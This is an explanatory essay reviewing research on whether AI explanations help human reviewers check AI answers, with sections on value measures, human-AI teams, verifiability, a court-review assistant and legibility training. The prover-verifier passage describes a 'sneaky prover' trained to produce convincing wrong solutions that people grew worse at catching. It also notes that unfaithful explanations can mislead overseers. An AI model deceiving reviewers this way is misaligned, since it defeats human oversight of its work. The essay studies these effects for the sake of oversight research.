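complementary value = R(X) − R(A)

behavioural value = people's average payoff with the explanation − their average payoff without it

The theoretical value is the most that anyone could gain from the evidence. The complementary value is the part of the evidence that people's own decisions don't already capture, and the behavioural value is the gain people actually show.

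The explanation doesn't appear in the first two formulas. Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal reader who has the evidence gains nothing from an explanation computed from it, for much the same reason that processing data can't add information about its source. Such an explanation can therefore help only readers who can't make full use of the evidence, such as anyone with 20 seconds to read a 5,000-word log. The proof applies even to a summary of a network's activations, because the input determines them, but not to explanations that draw on information found in neither the evidence nor the system's prediction.

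To compare explanations, Guo and colleagues also calculate R(Z), the ideal reader's payoff from the explanation Z alone. Suppose half of all overnight migrations are faulty and a company tries two summaries of the log, with these made-up results.

| Share of right verdicts | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Best blind policy | 50% | 50% |
| Reviewers without a summary | 65% | 65% |
| Reviewers with the summary | 75% | 75% |
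| Ideal reader with only the summary | 90% | 75% |
| Ideal reader with the full log | 95% | 95% |

Both summaries have a theoretical value of 45 points, a complementary value of 30 and a behavioural value of 10, so they would look equally good in an ordinary experiment. But reviewers with summary A fall 15 points short of what its text supports, so the company should work on the layout, the training or the time allowed. Reviewers with summary B already do as well as its text allows, and the information needed to gain the other 20 points is missing from the summary. This split is only a guide, because reviewers who also open the log can do better than the summary alone allows.

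Value in this sense differs from information in bits. Suppose 5% of jobs are faulty, and a warning light comes on for 10% of jobs, 20% of which are faulty. The light provides about 0.024 bits of information about the right verdict. But a reviewer who counts both kinds of error equally would still approve every job, so the light's value is zero.

### Losses in the text and losses in the reader

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to two earlier experiments on judging text. In one, people decided whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their unaided decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. Highlighting the ten words that mattered most to a classifier raised accuracy by 10 points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8.

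But highlighting ten random words raised it by 7 points. The margins of error for the real and random highlights overlap, so the choice of words may have mattered little. People may simply have read more closely when some words stood out.

In the other experiment, people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. Four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. Most people can tell whether a review is positive by reading it, and the explanations contained almost no information that people's own decisions didn't already reflect. Researchers could have learned this before designing any explanations by running a pilot study without them.

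In the interpretability test, Guo and colleagues trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The reader saw a prompt, a model's continuation and descriptions of one to five sparse autoencoder features, then judged whether the model had been trained on toxic or harmless comments. With three features, the descriptions alone gave an ideal reader about 96% of the possible gain, and further features added nothing. The actual reader gained 2 points of accuracy from three features and 4 from five, so most of the loss came from the reader's failure to use the information in the descriptions.

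That reader was Qwen3-14B, a language model standing in for a person, so the result is weak evidence about human auditors. But the fourth and fifth features, which were redundant for an ideal reader, helped the model. Some repetition may be worth the added length when the reader is imperfect.

In practice, the measure also requires somebody to know the right answers to a sample of cases. Even then, the ideal reader could memorise the answer to any text that occurs only once and look perfect. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar texts, so the estimated ideal depends partly on how they group them.

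### Teams of people and machines

People with AI help often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. The table gives the differences as Hedges' g.

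| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, for choices among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

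Human-AI teams outperformed both the person and the AI system working alone mainly on tasks where the person was the stronger partner. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and an AI system 73%, but together they reached 90%. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% and the AI system 73%, and together they scored only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI system. If so, oversight gets harder as AI systems improve, because reviewers will be the weaker partner on more tasks.

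Explanations made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same studies in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and recorded which ones told participants the right answer after each case. Only 10 of the 74 papers did so in any condition. Teams that had explanations but not this feedback did worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (−0.31). Teams that had both tended to do better (0.30), although the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48.

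Real readers have to learn how explanations relate to the truth, which an ideal reader already knows. Without feedback, participants can't find out whether a confident explanation usually accompanies a right answer. But no study in the set compared groups with and without feedback, and only 24 results involved both feedback and explanations. The studies that gave feedback may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

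### Following a line through a maze

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) offer a simpler account of why explanations so often fail. They argue that an explanation helps a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that it helps the person verify the AI's answer. In their main example, an AI system says that a maze has a way through and draws the route. The person can check the route just by following the line and looking for walls, whereas finding one might require trying many dead ends.

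A maze with 20 forks and two branches at each has about a million possible routes. A line drawn along the correct route shows which branch to take at every fork. An ideal reader could work out the route from the maze alone, so the line would add nothing, but it lets a person check one route instead of searching through many. NP problems have the same asymmetry, since a proposed solution can be checked quickly even when finding one may take a long search.

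A system doesn't have to be very accurate to help in this way. Suppose a person solves 80% of problems alone, and an AI system solves only 10% but gives explanations that always show whether its answer is right. The person accepts the right answers and attempts the rest alone. If they solve 80% of those too, the total solved is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation allowed people to check the answer, and in all five, people and the AI system together did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so when people saw only the AI system's answer and confidence. This pattern fits the theory well, although Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking.

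Explanations in the same format can make one answer checkable but not another. A reader can confirm where Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in an encyclopedia article that names his birthplace. But highlighting a film review's praise for the special effects doesn't show whether the review is favourable, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

Guo and colleagues dispute the theory, arguing that an explanation can help without revealing the answer, for instance by warning people that the system is unreliable so that they use their own knowledge. The hotel-review study seems to support them, since people made better decisions with highlights that proved nothing than with no highlights. But Fok and Weld's claim is about the human-AI team beating the AI system as well, and they list this study as one where the team didn't. So an explanation that can't be checked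 may improve a weak reviewer's decisions without making the reviewer a useful check on a stronger system.

Fok and Weld also argue that faithfulness matters little for a single decision. If the drawn route avoids every wall, it doesn't matter how the system found it. This holds when the overseer is judging an answer, but an unfaithful explanation will mislead an overseer who wants to know what the system did, such as whether it ran the tests or followed a hint.

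### Default judgments in Los Angeles

Court papers are a good test of explanations that make checking faster, because the evidence is on file but takes a long time to find. When someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the court can grant a default judgment, a ruling for the party that sued. Staff at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County handle up to 30,000 requests for these judgments from debt collectors a year and spend about four minutes on each, although a case file averages 55 pages. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented it, and 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

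They then built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements. For each one, it finds the relevant pages and copies quotes and tables from them. A program discards any quote that doesn't appear in the file. A language model then writes a recommendation based on the remaining quotes, with links to the pages. Invented evidence, which is common in natural language autoencoders' descriptions, is therefore unlikely to reach the reviewer as a quote.

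The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and randomly gave some of them the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases, with at most ten minutes for each. The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 26%, or about 13 seconds.

| Requirement | Correct without assistant | Correct with assistant | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
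| Date of last payment, and suit filed in time | 78% | 88% | 34% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 30% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 31% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 18% (not significant) |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 98% | 7% (not significant) |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 30% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 91% | 24% |

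The time savings of 24% to 34% apply to five of the seven requirements, and the gains in accuracy were significant only for the first three. Proof of agreement is usually in one predictable place, so there was little search time to save. Establishing the chain of ownership takes reasoning across several documents, which a reviewer still has to do after finding the pages.

For the payment date, the published figures imply that a verdict carried about 0.19 bits without the assistant and 0.32 with it. An error-free verdict requires 0.63 bits. The students also took a third less time with the assistant.

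Some of the gain may come from students trusting the assistant. Averaged over the seven requirements, unaided students were right 88.4% of the time, students with the assistant 93.7%, and the assistant alone 92.7%, so accepting every recommendation would have produced most of the improvement. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but no group received recommendations without citations, so the experiment can't show how much the citations contributed.

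The analysis also covers only 204 reviews from each group. The 66 students had 12 cases each, which should have produced about twice as many reviews, and the researchers don't explain the difference. The students were new to the work, had more than twice as long per case as court staff, and followed a checklist that the court doesn't use. The researchers plan a year-long study at the court.

### Why a page number can beat an argument

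Naming one page out of 55 takes only 5.8 bits. If each page holds 300 words, reading the whole file at an ordinary pace would take over an hour. The page number saves the reviewer most of that hour and leads them to evidence that the assistant didn't write. If the assistant misread the file, a longer argument from it would rest on the same misreading and couldn't correct the mistake, but a reviewer who opens the page can.

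Worledge and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with 206 law students that compared the two approaches more directly. AI highlighting in legal complaints cut task time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

This works only if people look at the evidence. In Kim, Vaughan and colleagues' experiment with factual questions, most participants never clicked a link. The court assistant put the quoted words directly under each recommendation, so people could do a first check without leaving the page.

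A citation is also better at proving that something is present than that it is absent. For the three requirements with significant gains in accuracy, the published rates imply that students wrongly rejected about 93 sound items without the assistant and 41 with it. But they caught 53 of the 65 real defects without it and 55 with it, so nearly all the improvement came from finding evidence that was there. A quote can show that the file gives a payment date, but if the file gives none, there is nothing to quote, and the reviewer must trust the assistant's search or repeat it.

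By contrast, when students checked the amount requested, they caught 17 of 18 defects with the assistant and 11 without it, though they also rejected a few more sound requests with it. A defect in this check is a mismatch between two figures in the file, so the assistant can show them together.

### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

Some answers have no source to cite because the evidence is the reasoning itself. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried to train a model at OpenAI to write reasoning that people can check. They first trained it only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but it began to solve each problem in several ways, and its solutions eventually became largely unintelligible. As training went on, people given 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions more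 slowly and less accurately.

The researchers then turned training into a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The prover plays one of two roles. As the helpful prover, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. As the sneaky prover, it earns a reward for wrong solutions that the verifier finds convincing. Each round has two steps:

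1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using examples from all earlier rounds.
2. The prover practises both roles against that verifier.

The game is meant to produce two properties borrowed from the theory of proofs. Completeness means that the helpful prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, however well the prover disguises it. Kirchner and colleagues prove that an ideal version of the game has a stable outcome exactly when both properties hold. Real models only approximate this ideal, and nobody can test a verifier against every possible deception.

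Distortion here is measured by a limited verifier's wrong verdicts, rather than by the error in a rebuilt activation as with natural language autoencoders. Training worked with verifiers roughly 60 to 1,000 times smaller than the prover, measured by training compute. It became unstable with a verifier 10,000 times smaller, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool.

The researchers also tested whether people benefited, collecting 15,983 judgements from 75 paid reviewers, who again had 45 seconds per solution. The reviewers became faster and more accurate as the helpful prover went through more rounds. By the end, they judged its solutions about as well as those of the original model, which had learned from human-written mathematics. The prover also solved far more problems than that model.

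The researchers also report that people found the sneaky prover's mistakes harder to spot in later rounds. This finding came from a pilot study in which ten reviewers saw the rounds in order over a month, so tiredness or practice could have affected the result. If the finding is right, the training also produces a model skilled at deceiving people, which could be useful for training reviewers but would be dangerous to deploy.

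### The price of legibility

The legible model solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) give the accuracies as 60% for the legible model and 80% for the other.

Whether the loss of accuracy is worthwhile depends on how much harm wrong answers do. A reviewer who could check the legible model's answers perfectly would accept 60 right answers in 100 and no wrong ones. Accepting everything from the other model would give 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The legible model is the better choice if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Real reviewers make mistakes with both models, which narrows the legible model's advantage.

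Kim and Lee tried to avoid this loss of accuracy by dividing the work, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. One model solves the problem, and a second rewrites the solution to make it easier to check while keeping the same answer. With small models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translator's versions 56.9%, while Kim and Lee's own version of the original game reached only 22.3%. The rewritten solutions looked shorter and better organised, but no people tested them, so whether they were easier to check remains unknown. The translator is faithful only to the solver's answer, and its reasoning may be quite different from the solver's. That is harmless for a mathematics problem but misleading in an account of what an agent did.

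Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, looked for a similar trade-off in models not trained to be legible. They gave weak models the opening part of a stronger model's reasoning trace, cut at many lengths, and recorded how often the weak models then reached the right answer. Across 84,396 traces from 12 models, a model's accuracy had a correlation of −0.39 with how helpful its traces were to weak models. The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came eleventh in helpfulness. But Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the next two in accuracy, came first, so a capable model can write traces that weaker ones can follow.

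The weak models in this test received only traces that led to right answers. A trace that is easy to follow might lead a reader to a wrong answer just as easily as to a right one. Roytburg and colleagues found some evidence that the score also predicts how well weak models verify traces in mathematics and logic, where each step follows from the last. The link was weaker for traces that depended on facts, which a reader can't confirm from the trace alone.

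### When checking is as hard as solving

The answer is much harder to check if the maze has three exits and the question is which one is nearest. A drawn route to one exit proves that the exit can be reached, but doesn't show how far away the other two are. Fok and Weld suggest that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help. Even then, the reader would have to trust that each route is the shortest, or search for a shorter one.

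Other judgements can't be checked when they are made. Many of the studies that Fok and Weld list asked people to predict whether a defendant would offend again or a borrower would default. An explanation can show which facts a prediction rests on, but those facts don't settle the outcome, because two people with identical records may behave differently. Legibility training has the same difficulty, since training both players in the game requires problems with known answers. Kirchner and colleagues hope that habits learned on such problems will carry over to others, but they trained on only one kind of problem and didn't test this.

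Checking also requires knowledge. Anyone who knows that a path can't cross walls can check a line drawn through a maze, but most readers of DeepSeek R1's exam solutions couldn't check the calculus, even with arguments on both sides. The citation summaries for web agents had a different problem, because a link to a price can't show whether the agent missed a better source.

Explanations can still help if they make part of the check easier. For example, an agent that has migrated a database could give the reviewer a command that counts the rows in the old and new databases. The reviewer could run it in seconds without relying on the agent's account, whereas reading quotes from the migration log couldn't confirm that no records were lost. Different totals would prove that something went wrong, but equal totals wouldn't prove that every record was intact, because a damaged record still counts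 as a row.
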